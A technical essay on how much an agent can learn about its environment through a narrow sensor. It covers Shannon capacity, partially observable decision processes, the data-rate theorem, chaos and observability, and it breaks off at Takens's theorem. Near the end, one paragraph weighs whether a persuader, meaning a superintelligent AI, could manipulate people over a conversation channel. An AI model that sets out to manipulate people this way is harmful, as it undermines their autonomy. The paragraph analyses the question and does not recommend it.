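# Recovering a complex environment through a narrow sensor: what time and model capacity can and cannot do

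## The claim, and what it means to recover an environment

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in readings from its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a warehouse robot, or a computer program. It has only a record of those readings, so it must infer anything else about its surroundings from that record or already know it. A video camera provides a rich record, but a detector that shows only "light" or "dark" once a second provides at most 86,400 bits a day, even in a place as complex as a railway station.

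People who think about agents with narrow sensors often assume that such an agent only needs more time to learn about its environment. The strong form of this assumption is that an agent can infer any fact about any environment through any sensor, given enough time and a large enough internal model. The weak form is that an agent can eventually infer everything that affects its sensor.

In a well-known version of the claim, from the short story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky (2008) asserts that a superintelligent reasoner "hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" within three frames of a falling apple. He does not hold the strong form, since he grants in the same story that an agent can learn nothing about a quantity from a reading uncorrelated with it. The strong form requires what control theory calls observability, which the blogger billjackson7 describes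 in *Interface-bound agents #2* as "the ability to infer any state of the environment from sensor inputs", with "arbitrarily powerful" processing behind the sensor. It amounts to saying that every environment is observable through any sensor. The blogger does not believe this, and argues in *Interface bound agents #3* that the sensor limits the accuracy of the agent's estimates however intelligent the agent is.

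A simple case refutes the strong form. A coin lies under a cup in a locked room, and the agent's only sensor is a thermometer in another country. If the coin has no effect on the thermometer, and nothing that does affect it is correlated with how the coin landed, no record, however long, will reveal heads or tails. The weak form excludes such facts, so it is the version worth arguing about. But it also has a gap. When two lamps shine on one light meter, each affects the reading, but the reading determines only their combined brightness.

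### State, law and world

"Working out the environment" can mean several things. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens its account of acting under uncertainty with the example of a robot that travels between hallway intersections in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots or fails to move, and it sometimes mistakes a T-junction for an L-junction.

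The robot may not know where it is. Its location is a hidden state, a current condition of the environment that the sensor shows only in part. The robot may also not know the law, the rule by which the state changes, such as how often a command to advance one intersection fails to move it. And it may not know which of several possible worlds it is in, such as which of two buildings it was switched on in.

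Time affects each of these differently. A state goes out of date, so the robot has to keep estimating its location for as long as it moves. A law doesn't change, so a robot that has recorded its wheels slipping for a year can use all of that year's evidence. More evidence helps the robot tell which of the two buildings it is in only if they would at some point produce different readings, which never happens if their corridors match exactly.

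Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Synchronizing to the Environment*, treat the first two tasks separately. They describe a machine with three internal states, A, B and C, which emits a 0 or a 1 at each transition. The agent sees only the digits. If it does not know how the machine works, it can count how often each block of digits occurs and, by watching long enough, estimate the blocks' probabilities as accurately as it likes. If it already has a correct model of the machine, it only has to work out which state the machine is in, and once it has done so they call it "synchronized". An agent can have the right model without knowing the current state, and even an agent with perfect block counts still has to infer the three states from them.

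### Two meanings of "enough time"

Time can mean time spent observing, which lengthens the record, or time spent computing, which extracts more from a record of fixed length. Yudkowsky's story separates the two. A message arrives at one binary digit per second for about a month and a half, and then humanity analyses it for ten years before the next instalment.

An observer can run out of observation time or computing time while having plenty of the other. Someone who has seen one card from a shuffled deck cannot work out the order of the rest, however long they think. A pseudorandom generator illustrates the opposite case, in which the observer has ample data but the computation takes too long. It is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long string of digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition: no polynomial-time algorithm,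 meaning one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the key's length, can distinguish the output from coin flips except by a negligible margin. Cryptographers conjecture that such programs exist. An observer who knew the program and had unlimited computing power could try every key until one fitted, but to a bounded observer the output looks like noise, and watching more of it does not help. The paper also points out that the classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, which matters for the definitions that follow.

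### Measuring what a sensor delivers

The measures come from the engineer Claude Shannon. Their unit is the bit, a word that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credits to J. W. Tukey. A choice among $N$ equally likely possibilities carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so a relay with two positions stores one bit and a teletype symbol from an alphabet of 32 carries five.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure of uncertainty is the entropy,

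$$H(X) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A detector that shows "dark" seven times in eight and "light" otherwise has an entropy of about 0.54 bits per reading, because an observer can usually guess the result in advance.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a quantity. The mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, measures how much a reading $Y$ reveals about a hidden quantity $X$. It is the uncertainty about $X$ minus the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Shannon's example is a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols per second, with zeros and ones equally common, and garbles one in a hundred. Although 990 symbols per second arrive correctly, the line conveys only 919 bits per second, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty subtracts 81 bits per second from the original 1,000. If half the symbols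 were wrong, the receiver would learn nothing from the line, because it could get half of them right by tossing a coin.

A channel's capacity is the highest rate of mutual information between its input and output, over all possible input sources. Shannon proved that suitable encoding can make errors as rare as we like at any rate below capacity, and that some uncertainty must remain at any rate above it.

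A channel can reach its capacity only with a "suitable encoding". In a telegraph system, an engineer designs the transmitter to use the wire efficiently. Usually no one designs the encoding for an agent's observation channel, the route by which the environment affects its inputs. Capacity is therefore an upper limit on the sensor's rate, and the actual rate may be far lower. Shannon makes the same point about the teletype, whose actual rate depends on the source that feeds it.

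### The partially observed decision process

Kaelbling and colleagues describe the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical setting for an agent that acts without seeing the whole state. It has six parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$; a reward for each state and action; a set of possible observations; and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of observing $o$ on arriving in $s'$ after action $a$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

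The agent keeps a belief state $b$, a probability for every state. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)} .$$

The sum applies the law to the old belief to predict the present state. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to states that make the new observation likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If the agent does this correctly, it can discard its old records, because the belief state already contains all their information about the present state.

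In Kaelbling and colleagues' small example, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. The agent can open a door or take a small penalty to listen, and when it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's door 85% of the time. If both doors start out equally likely, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85 after one growl from the left and about 0.97 after a second. A growl from the right after one from the left returns it to 0.50. The first listen provides only 0.39 bits of information. With the example's rewards, the best policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other. When listening is 65% reliable, the difference must be five.

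All this assumes what Kaelbling and colleagues call "a complete and correct model" of how the world works. The belief update recovers the state but takes the law and the world as given.

### A ring of eight rooms

A smaller example shows how a one-bit sensor can resolve more than one bit of uncertainty. Eight rooms form a ring. Room 1 is lit and the other seven are dark. The agent has no choice of movement and goes around the ring one room per step, always in the same direction. At each step, its sensor reads "light" or "dark". The agent knows all of this but not its own position, which at the start is equally likely to be any of the eight rooms, so its initial uncertainty is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits.

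If a reading is light, the agent is in room 1 and can then track its position by counting steps. A dark reading rules out one starting room.

| Dark readings in a row | Starting rooms still possible | Bits still missing | Chance that the next reading is light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3.00 | 1 in 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.81 | 1 in 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.58 | 1 in 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 2.32 | 1 in 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 1 in 4 |
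| 5 | 3 | 1.58 | 1 in 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00 | certain |

Seven readings always suffice, because after seven dark rooms the eighth must be the lit one. The average is $(1+2+3+4+5+6+7+7)/8 = 4.375$ readings. If the first room is lit, the reading removes all 3 bits at once, but this happens only one time in eight. If it is dark, the reading removes 0.19 bits. The average over both outcomes is the 0.54 bits calculated above, and the sensor's one-bit limit applies to this average. In this ring, the average reaches a full bit only at the seventh reading, which the agent needs only if the first six rooms are dark.

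The quick success rests on four assumptions, and each can fail separately.

The agent had a map. Without one, it could not tell a ring of eight rooms with one lit room from a ring of sixteen with two lit rooms opposite each other, because both give a light reading on every eighth step. An agent that does not suspect a ring and only tallies single readings will find that one in eight is light and mistake the sequence for flips of a biased coin. Crutchfield and Feldman describe the general effect, in which regularities that an agent misses look random to it. Here the agent has to tally blocks of eight readings to discover that the first seven determine the eighth.

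The motion in the ring was regular. The four-square corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues shows what happens when motion is unreliable. Three of its squares look alike, and the third from the left is a visible goal. A command to move east works nine times in ten and otherwise sends the agent west. An agent that starts in one of the look-alike squares, moves east twice and never sees the goal ends up 74% sure that it is in the easternmost square, with 16% on the second square and 10% on the first. It cannot rule out any of the three until it sees the goal. An unreliable carrier in the ring would likewise make the agent's count of steps drift after every sighting of the light.

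So far the sensor has made no errors. Suppose instead that it gets one reading in ten wrong, whether the room is light or dark. A first reading of "light" then raises the probability of room 1 from 12.5% to only 56%, because the reading could be an error from any of the seven dark rooms. As long as the motion stays regular, these errors only make recovery slower, because the same room comes round every eight steps and the errors average out over many laps.

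Finally, the example had exactly one lit room, and the time needed to find one's place depends on the pattern of light and dark. Feldman and Crutchfield (2002), in *Synchronizing to Periodicity*, calculated how long an observer who knows a repeating pattern needs to find its place in it, for every two-symbol pattern with a period of up to 23. There are sixteen distinct patterns of period eight, if one ignores the starting point and treats light and dark as interchangeable. In all sixteen, the observer initially lacks 3 bits of information about its position, but the average time needed to gain them ranges from 3 to 5.375 readings. One of the fastest patterns is dark, dark, dark, light, dark, light, light, light. Every run of three consecutive readings occurs at exactly one place in it, so each reading provides a full bit. If only rooms 1 and 5 are lit, the readings repeat every four steps,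 and the agent can never learn which half of the ring it is in.

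## How fast information arrives and how fast the world changes

The agent in the ring of eight rooms needed only 3 bits, after which it could follow the regular motion by counting steps. Most environments hold far more than 3 bits, and many keep producing new ones. For an agent with a narrow sensor, it therefore matters both how much there is to learn and how quickly its knowledge goes out of date.

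### Why a larger model adds nothing to a reading

Suppose the world is in state $X$, the sensor produces a reading $Y$ that depends on $X$, and a model computes an estimate $Z$ from $Y$. The data processing inequality is the theorem that

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y),$$

so the estimate cannot carry more information about the world than the reading did. The proof is short. One can split the information that $Y$ and $Z$ jointly carry about $X$ in two ways:

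$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because anyone who already has $Y$ learns nothing more about $X$ from a calculation based on $Y$. The last term on the right cannot be negative, and the inequality follows. The argument does not depend on the size of the model. If a lamp is on half the time and a detector misreports it one time in ten, each reading gives an average of 0.53 bits of information about whether the lamp is on. A model of any size that receives one such reading will still be wrong at least one time in ten.

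The inequality applies to all of a model's inputs together, and a real model usually has inputs besides the current reading. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) states that the output cannot contain more information about an unknown mechanism than the observations and background information together contain. For example, a program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate fills in the missing detail using plates in its training data. The result is a guess that may be right for an ordinary plate but will tend to be wrong for an unusual one.

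The same paper points out that a limited procedure may extract much less information than the inputs contain. More computation can bring it closer to that amount, but never above it. Finzi and colleagues propose a separate measure, "epiplexity", for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. By that measure, a deterministic calculation can create information. This does not contradict the inequality, because Shannon's measure assumes unlimited computing power.

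### A limit on the rate is not a limit on the total

A sensor with a capacity of $C$ bits per second can deliver up to $CT$ bits in $T$ seconds. If the world does not change and a description of it takes $K$ bits, the agent can in principle read all of it in about $K/C$ seconds. A one-megabyte picture contains 8 million bits, so a sensor that delivers one bit a second needs about 93 days to transmit it.

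That figure assumes that every reading is about something the agent doesn't yet know. An agent that can only repeat the same noisy measurement does much worse. When it averages $N$ readings with independent random errors, the typical error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so each further bit of accuracy takes four times as many readings, and ten further bits take about a million times as many. The agent can still reach any accuracy with enough readings, as long as the quantity stays fixed and the errors are independent.

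The blogger billjackson7 combines Shannon's capacity with the data processing inequality and correctly concludes that an estimate contains at most $C$ bits per second about the true state. But the blogger also claims in the post's title that the sensor bounds the *accuracy* of the estimate. A limit per second does not imply this for a static world, because the agent can keep accumulating information about the same state. The claim about accuracy also requires the state to change while the agent is reading it.

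### Static scenes and prior knowledge

Knowing something about the scene beforehand can also greatly reduce the number of bits the agent has to read. Suppose exactly one of eight rooms is lit, and the agent has a meter that measures the total light from any group of rooms. It can measure rooms 5 to 8 together, then rooms 3, 4, 7 and 8, then the even-numbered rooms. Each room gives a different pattern of three readings, so three measurements always identify the lit room. This works only because the agent knows that just one room is lit. If rooms 2, 3 and 5 were all lit, each measurement would pick up light from exactly one room, just as if only room 8 were lit.

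Compressed sensing generalises this trick. Candès, Romberg and Tao, and independently Donoho, published its founding theorems in 2006. Suppose a scene of $n$ pixels is built mostly from $k$ significant components, out of $n$ possible ones in a known set such as wavelets (small ripples of various sizes and positions). If each measurement adds up the pixels with random weights, then roughly $k\log(n/k)$ measurements, up to a constant factor, are enough to recover the scene. The logarithm appears because the measurements must also identify *which* $k$ components matter. For an image of 65,536 pixels with 1,000 significant components, the formula with base-2 logarithms gives about 6,000 measurements, about an eleventh of the number of pixels.

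When there are far fewer measurements than pixels, countless scenes fit the data. The recovery procedure picks the one whose components have the smallest total absolute size, which favours scenes with few components and can be computed efficiently. If the real scene can't be built from a few components in the chosen set, as with television static, the procedure will return a wrong picture.

*Single-Pixel Imaging via Compressive Sampling* (2008), by Duarte and colleagues at Rice University, describes a camera built on this principle. An array of tiny mirrors reflects light from a random selection of points in the scene onto one light detector, which records a single number before the mirrors change to another random pattern. From 1,300 such numbers, about one for every fifty pixels, the group reconstructed a recognisable 65,536-pixel image of a printed letter R. The scene had to stay still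 throughout. The camera also had the advantage of choosing its measurements by controlling the mirrors, and a later section discusses agents that cannot choose theirs.

More time cannot make up for readings taken at the wrong moments, even in a regular world. billjackson7 uses sound as an example. A sensor that samples a sound $f$ times per second can reconstruct frequencies up to $f/2$, so 8,000 samples per second are enough for intelligible speech and 100 are not. Frequencies above the limit are subject to aliasing, the effect that makes wagon wheels appear to turn backwards in films. At 100 samples per second, a steady tone of 70 cycles per second can produce the same readings as one of 30 or 130, and even a thousand-year record would not be enough to tell them apart. The limit of $f/2$ applies when the agent knows only that the sound contains no higher frequencies. An agent that knew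 the tone lay between 50 and 100 cycles per second could correctly identify it as 70.

In *The Visual Microphone*, Davis and colleagues (2014) recovered sound from silent video of everyday objects. Speech makes a crisp packet vibrate by far less than the width of a pixel, but the movement slightly changes the brightness of many pixels along the packet's edges. The researchers measured the movement by combining these changes. With a high-speed camera that took thousands of frames per second, they recovered intelligible speech from a packet behind soundproof glass.

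The researchers also tried an ordinary camera at 60 frames per second. They recovered frequencies several times higher than the frame rate, although aliasing would normally hide everything above 30 cycles per second. This was possible because most consumer cameras read the rows of an image one after another, so each frame contains many samples taken at slightly different times. To use these samples, the researchers had to know the timing of the rows and assume that the object moved as a whole. The result is consistent with the capacity limit, because a video camera delivers millions of bits a second and intelligible speech needs only a few thousand.

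### When the world changes: the data-rate theorem

In another example from the blogger billjackson7, a robot arranges ten objects on an 8 × 8 grid. Each object's position takes 6 bits to specify, 3 for each coordinate, so all ten take 60 bits. If the robot's commands carry one bit a second, it needs at least 60 seconds. The blogger concludes that if vibration makes the objects drift off their squares within about ten seconds, no amount of intelligence will get them all into place.

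The conclusion is right, but it depends on how fast disorder appears compared with how fast the channel can correct it, rather than on comparing 60 seconds with ten. Suppose each of the ten objects slips to one of the four neighbouring squares every ten seconds. Describing the slips takes 20 bits, or 2 bits per second, and a channel that carries one bit per second can't keep up. If only one object slips every ten seconds, there are 40 possible slips. A six-bit command can specify any of them, which leaves four bits in every ten seconds for the original job. The robot finishes in 150 seconds and can then keep the objects in order indefinitely, even though the first arrangement took far longer than the interval between slips.

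Control theorists have made this comparison exact. Take a single number that the law multiplies by a constant at every step, $x_{t+1} = a x_t$, and suppose the agent knows $a$ and knows that $x$ lies somewhere in an interval of width $L_0$. Each step stretches the interval by a factor of $|a|$. A reading of $R$ bits distinguishes $2^R$ cases, so at best it divides the interval into $2^R$ equal pieces and identifies the one that contains $x$. After $t$ steps the width is

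$$L_t = \left(\frac{|a|}{2^R}\right)^t L_0 ,$$

which shrinks only if $R > \log_2|a|$. This is the data-rate theorem in its simplest form.

With $a = 4$, the threshold is 2 bits per step. With a one-bit sensor, the interval doubles at every step, so an initial uncertainty of 1 grows to 1,024 after ten steps. With 3 bits, it halves at every step and falls to 1/1,024 over the same period. With exactly 2 bits, it stays at 1. If $|a|$ is less than 1, the uncertainty shrinks without any sensor. For example, we can predict that a cup of coffee will be at room temperature by evening without knowing how hot it was at noon.

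In several dimensions, the law stretches or shrinks the state by different factors $\lambda_i$ along different directions (the eigenvalues of the matrix that replaces $a$). Kawan and Yüksel (2017), in *On optimal coding of non-linear dynamical systems*, give the threshold as

$$R > \sum_i \max\{0, \log_2|\lambda_i|\} .$$

With factors of 4, 2 and 1/2, an agent needs more than 3 bits per step, because the contraction in the third direction does not offset the expansion in the other two. Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004) report in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization* that several groups had reached the same threshold under different assumptions about the coding, which suggested to them that the threshold is a property of the system and not of any particular design.

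A larger model does not help here either. In *Lecture Summary*, Gupta and Murray state the theorem without limiting the encoder's memory or processing, and the threshold still applies. They add that $R$ only has to meet the threshold as a long-run average, so an agent can tolerate a few poor readings if better ones follow.

The theorem assumes better conditions than most agents have. *Remote state estimation problem* (Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky, 2020) studies a version in which a coder at the far end of the channel measures the state completely, knows the law, and sends whichever bits are most useful to the receiver. An agent sensing a natural environment has no such coder. Suppose $x_{t+1} = 4x_t$ and the agent's detector shows only whether $x$ is positive or negative. The detector could carry one bit per step, but the sign never changes, so readings after the first add no information.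 An agent below the threshold is certain to lose track of the state, and it may still lose track above the threshold.

A one-bit sensor can be too slow to track an agent's position and still reveal a fixed fact about it, as a change to the ring of rooms shows. As before, only room 1 is lit, but at each step the carrier now moves the agent forward by 0, 2, 4 or 6 rooms, each with a probability of one quarter. The jumps create 2 new bits per step, and the sensor can deliver at most one. Because every jump is even, an agent that starts in an odd-numbered room always stays in one, and after each jump it is equally likely to be in room 1, 3, 5 or 7. It sees the light a quarter of the time, so its readings provide 0.81 bits per step. Over 100 steps it receives about 81 of the 200 bits that describe its path, and it can never recover the rest. However, the agent can easily find out whether its room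 number is odd or even, because that never changes. If it started in an odd-numbered room, the chance of 20 dark readings in a row is only 0.3%.

### Nonlinear systems

billjackson7 admits to having been "fast and loose" with nonlinear systems, in which the stretching differs from place to place. The data-rate theorem does extend to them, with entropy in place of the logarithms of fixed factors. There is more than one kind of entropy, because there is more than one thing an agent might want from its estimate.

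Topological entropy counts the trajectories that an observer could tell apart. Call two trajectories distinguishable over $n$ steps if they are at least a distance $\varepsilon$ apart at some point, and let $r(n,\varepsilon)$ be the largest number of trajectories that are all distinguishable from one another. Then

$$h_{\text{top}} = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\,\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\log_2 r(n,\varepsilon).$$

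The data-rate limit for state estimation is the smallest channel capacity above which a receiver can keep its error below any chosen level, provided that its first estimate is good enough (Hafstein and Kawan, 2018, *Numerical approximation of the data-rate limit for state estimation under communication constraints*). Kawan and Yüksel show that a lower rate, the metric entropy, can be enough if only the average error matters. Metric entropy takes into account how often the system follows each kind of trajectory.

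A simple case is the rule "multiply by 4 and keep only the fractional part", applied to a number between 0 and 1. Written in base 4, the number is a string of digits, and each step deletes the first one. The number of distinguishable trajectories grows fourfold per step, so the topological entropy is 2 bits per step. An agent whose sensor reads the leading digit receives exactly 2 bits per step. After 50 readings, it knows the starting point to 50 digits but the present state to only one. Further readings make its estimate of the starting point more precise but don't improve its estimate of the present state.

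An estimation scheme that runs close to the topological entropy is fragile. A small initial error can grow very large before the readings bring it under control, and Hafstein and Kawan point out that the entropy itself can jump when the law changes slightly. Matveev and Pogromsky therefore introduced restoration entropy in *Observation of nonlinear systems via finite capacity channels* (2019). It is the rate needed to keep the error within a fixed multiple of its initial size. For well-behaved regions it equals

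$$h_{\text{res}} = \lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\max_{x}\sum_i \max\{0,\log_2\alpha_i(t,x)\},$$

where $\alpha_i(t,x)$ are the factors by which the law stretches a tiny ball around $x$ over $t$ steps. The maximum over $x$ means that the worst place in the region sets the requirement.

The logistic map, $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, shows how topological entropy and restoration entropy can differ. The number of distinguishable trajectories doubles at every step, so the topological entropy is 1 bit. But errors near $x = 0$ grow fourfold per step, and a state that starts close enough to zero stays near it for any chosen number of steps, so the restoration entropy is 2 bits. The two entropies usually differ. Kawan (2018) proved in *On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* that, for a well-understood class of chaotic systems, they are equal only when the stretching has essentially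 the same long-run rate everywhere, and an arbitrarily small change to the law can destroy this property.

Kawan and colleagues note that any rate above the restoration entropy also allows the error to shrink exponentially. If the error has to shrink at a particular speed, the agent may need a still higher rate. *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents* (Kawan, 2016) gives the example of a system that settles towards zero like $e^{-t}$, so the agent needs no readings to keep the error bounded. If the error has to shrink like $e^{-2t}$, the agent needs 1.44 bits per unit of time.

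### What noise does to these thresholds

Suppose the law, which so far has contained no randomness, now includes an unpredictable shift in $x$ at each step, which can fall anywhere in a range of width $W$. The width of the uncertainty after each reading becomes $(|a|L + W)/2^R$, where $L$ is its previous width. With $a = 4$ and 3 bits per step, it settles at a floor of $W/4$. With exactly 2 bits, which held the uncertainty steady when there was no randomness, it grows by $W/4$ at every step. Gupta and Murray give the general version of this floor, which rises without limit as the rate approaches the threshold from above.

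Turning the formula around gives the price of accuracy. To hold the uncertainty at a width $L$, the agent needs

$$R = \log_2\!\left(|a| + \frac{W}{L}\right)$$

bits per step. For $a = 4$ and $W = 1$, an accuracy of one thousandth takes 10 bits per step, and one millionth takes 20. Arbitrarily high accuracy takes an infinite rate. Kawan and Yüksel (2016), in *Metric and topological entropy bounds for optimal coding of stochastic dynamical systems*, reach the corresponding conclusion for nonlinear systems. If the noise mixes the states thoroughly enough, no channel of finite capacity will make the error arbitrarily small, and even a tiny amount of noise can make the required rate jump. In practice this is less drastic than it sounds, because an agent that can live with an error somewhat larger than the noise needs only a modest rate.

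Noise in the sensor raises a separate problem. Saberi, Farokhi and Nair (2020), in *Bounded Estimation over Finite-State Channels*, consider an agent that needs a guarantee that its error will never exceed some bound, as a robot working next to people might. The relevant measure is then the channel's zero-error capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry messages with no possibility of confusion, because ordinary capacity allows rare mistakes. The zero-error capacity is zero for the usual textbook channels, which flip or lose each symbol independently with some probability. A run of errors can always last longer than the agent has prepared for, and an unstable system moves away from the agent's estimate in the meantime.

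The zero-error capacity can be positive if the errors follow a pattern, for instance if the channel never corrupts two symbols in a row. An agent that doesn't need guarantees can do much better. Kawan and Yüksel show that when the system itself is free of noise, independent random errors in the channel do not in general prevent estimates from eventually becoming as accurate as required and, with probability one, staying that accurate.

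### How far ahead a chaotic system can be forecast

The standard example of a chaotic system comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who in 1963 reduced the motion of a heated fluid to three equations:

$$\dot x = \sigma(y-x),\qquad \dot y = x(r-z)-y,\qquad \dot z = xy-bz,$$

usually with $\sigma = 10$, $r = 28$ and $b = 8/3$. The variables describe the strength of the circulation and the pattern of temperature. Nothing in the equations is random, but the circulation reverses direction at irregular intervals, and two almost identical starting points soon lead to different sequences of reversals. An observer can reconstruct all three variables from a record of just one of them, as the next section explains, but never with perfect precision.

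A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. If a small error grows on average like $e^{\lambda t}$, the exponent is $\lambda$. A system has one exponent for each independent direction. The largest exponent of the Lorenz system is about 0.91 per unit of time, so small errors double roughly every 0.77 units. In terms of the data-rate theorem, the system produces about 1.3 bits per unit of time, and a sensor with a good coder could follow a typical trajectory at little more than that rate.

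Never letting the error grow out of proportion requires about thirteen times as much capacity as following the system well on average. Hafstein and Kawan cite an earlier upper bound of 17.064 bits per unit of time on both the topological and the restoration entropy. Errors grow at exactly this rate at $x = y = z = 0$, where the fluid is at rest and unstable, so the restoration entropy equals this bound for any region that includes that point. Hafstein and Kawan computed a tighter upper bound of 15.373 for both entropies, but in such a region it can hold only for the topological entropy.

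Forecasting is the same problem with the sensor switched off. The agent has a stock of precision, and the system uses it up at a fixed rate. If the initial error is $\delta$ and the largest useful error is $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

In the Lorenz system, $x$ ranges over roughly 40 units. If a forecast counts as good until its error reaches 1, an initial error of 0.001 gives a forecast of 7.6 time units. An instrument a thousand times more precise extends the forecast to 15.2 time units, and one a million times more precise extends it to 22.9. Each thousandfold improvement adds 7.6 time units, and each extra bit of precision adds 0.77. An agent can extend its forecasts this way only until it reaches a source of error that it cannot reduce.

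Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use this result to argue that even unlimited intelligence would do poorly at some tasks. They define a superintelligence as something with as much computing power, memory and bandwidth as one likes, but subject to the laws of physics. It would have to work from approximate measurements, unlike the intellect Laplace imagined in 1814, which could predict everything because it knew every force and every position. Chaos turns a small uncertainty in those measurements into a large one. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum uncertainty at the atomic scale, which chaos can amplify to visible size surprisingly quickly. They give the example of weather simulations, which they say become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

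Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. An agent that cannot forecast the weather on a given day in March can still know the climate, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some systems, however, the statistics themselves shift chaotically, so they can't be predicted either. The authors think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

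### Steering without forecasting

Several readers of the post replied that prediction is the wrong test. People cope with the weather largely by preparing for whatever comes, and a skilled pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where the flippers can control it. Another reader went further and argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer. Because small differences have large effects, a weak push at the right moment can send the system almost anywhere, given precise enough measurements and a good enough model.

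The data-rate theorem supports much of this reply. In the case with $a = 4$, a random shift of width $W$ and 3 bits per step, an agent that also pushes $x$ back after each reading can keep it within a range $2W$ wide forever. If the readings stopped, the agent's forecast for ten steps later would be uncertain by about 600,000 times $W$. The agent can't predict the disturbances, but it doesn't need to, because it corrects each one soon after it happens.

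Steering a system can even take less information than following its state. Nair and colleagues define "feedback entropy" as the smallest data rate at which a controller can keep a system inside a chosen region. They compare it with topological entropy for the tent map, a rule that doubles distances and folds the interval from 0 to 1 back onto itself. Following the state takes 1 bit per step, but keeping it inside the interval takes none, because the rule never moves it outside. A more exacting goal requires more information. To hold a system at a single unstable point, the controller needs a rate above the sum of the logarithms of the stretching factors there, which for the tent map is again 1 bit per step.

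Other readers pointed out, though, that an agent that loses its connection to a chaotic system soon loses its influence over where the system goes. The system may also contain other agents who react faster and cancel the first agent's push, or who base their decisions on randomness that it cannot influence. Heninger and Johnson's argument is therefore strong against an adviser that has to predict everything from a single set of measurements, but weaker against an agent that can keep observing the system and correcting its actions.

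billjackson7 applies the same kind of reasoning to persuasion. A conversation carries perhaps a few hundred bits per second in each direction, while a person may take hours or days to act, and other people and events will change their mind in the meantime. To the blogger this makes a "hypnotic" kind of superpersuasion seem unlikely. The argument has the right form, since it compares the rate of the channel with the rate at which the target drifts, but it assumes that the persuader must estimate the state of the brain well enough to drive specific actions. A persuader who cares about one decision may need to track only the few things that bear on it. The post does not estimate how many bits per second that would take, and the answer would depend heavily on whether the persuader can come back the next day and try again.

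## Reconstructing a hidden state from a single sensor

A sensor with plenty of capacity can still miss part of its environment, as the thermometer missed the coin under the cup. An agent can recover a hidden variable only if that variable affects the sensor's readings. In deterministic systems it usually does, even if the sensor measures only one quantity. The theorems that establish this are the strongest mathematical support for the claim that a narrow sensor is enough, but they treat each reading as an exact number and so ignore the limits on bits per second.

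### Kálmán's test for linear systems

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced observability around 1960 for linear systems, in which the next value of each variable is a weighted sum of the present values. Write the state as a list $x_t$ of $n$ numbers, the law as $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ and the reading as $y_t = Cx_t$, where $A$ and $C$ contain the weights. The first $n$ readings are $Cx_0$, $CAx_0$ and so on up to $CA^{n-1}x_0$, which gives the agent $n$ equations for $n$ unknowns. It can solve them exactly when the matrix

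$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank $n$, which means that no row is a combination of the others.

If a system fails the test, waiting longer does not help. The Cayley–Hamilton theorem implies that every later row, such as $CA^n$, is a linear combination of the first $n$, so later readings add no new information. If an agent knows the law of a noise-free linear system with a hundred variables, a hundred readings are enough to work out its state if any number is.

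Take a trolley that rolls along a frictionless track. Its state consists of its position $p$ and its velocity $v$, and at each step $p$ increases by $v$ while $v$ stays the same. A sensor of position and a sensor of velocity give the matrices

$$\mathcal{O}_{\text{position}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O}_{\text{velocity}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

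The first matrix has rank 2. If the position sensor reads 3 and then 5, the velocity must be 2. The second matrix has rank 1 because both rows are the same. If the velocity sensor keeps reading 2, every starting position remains possible, no matter how long it runs.

Attaching the trolley to a wall with a spring makes its position recoverable from the velocity readings. The spring pulls harder the further the trolley is from its resting point, so the change in velocity between readings depends on the position. Observability therefore depends on both the sensor and the law of motion, and it can also depend on timing. If the sensor takes a reading exactly twice per oscillation, each reading is minus the one before, wherever the trolley started, so the position can't be recovered.

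### Takens's theorem

Kálmán's test covers only linear systems and assumes that the agent knows $A$ and $C$. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens published a theorem that drops both restrictions. It concerns a system whose state $s$ takes $d$ numbers to specify, with a smooth, reversible law $f$ that moves the state forward one step and a sensor $h$ that turns the state into one number. The agent collects $2d+1$ successive readings into a list,

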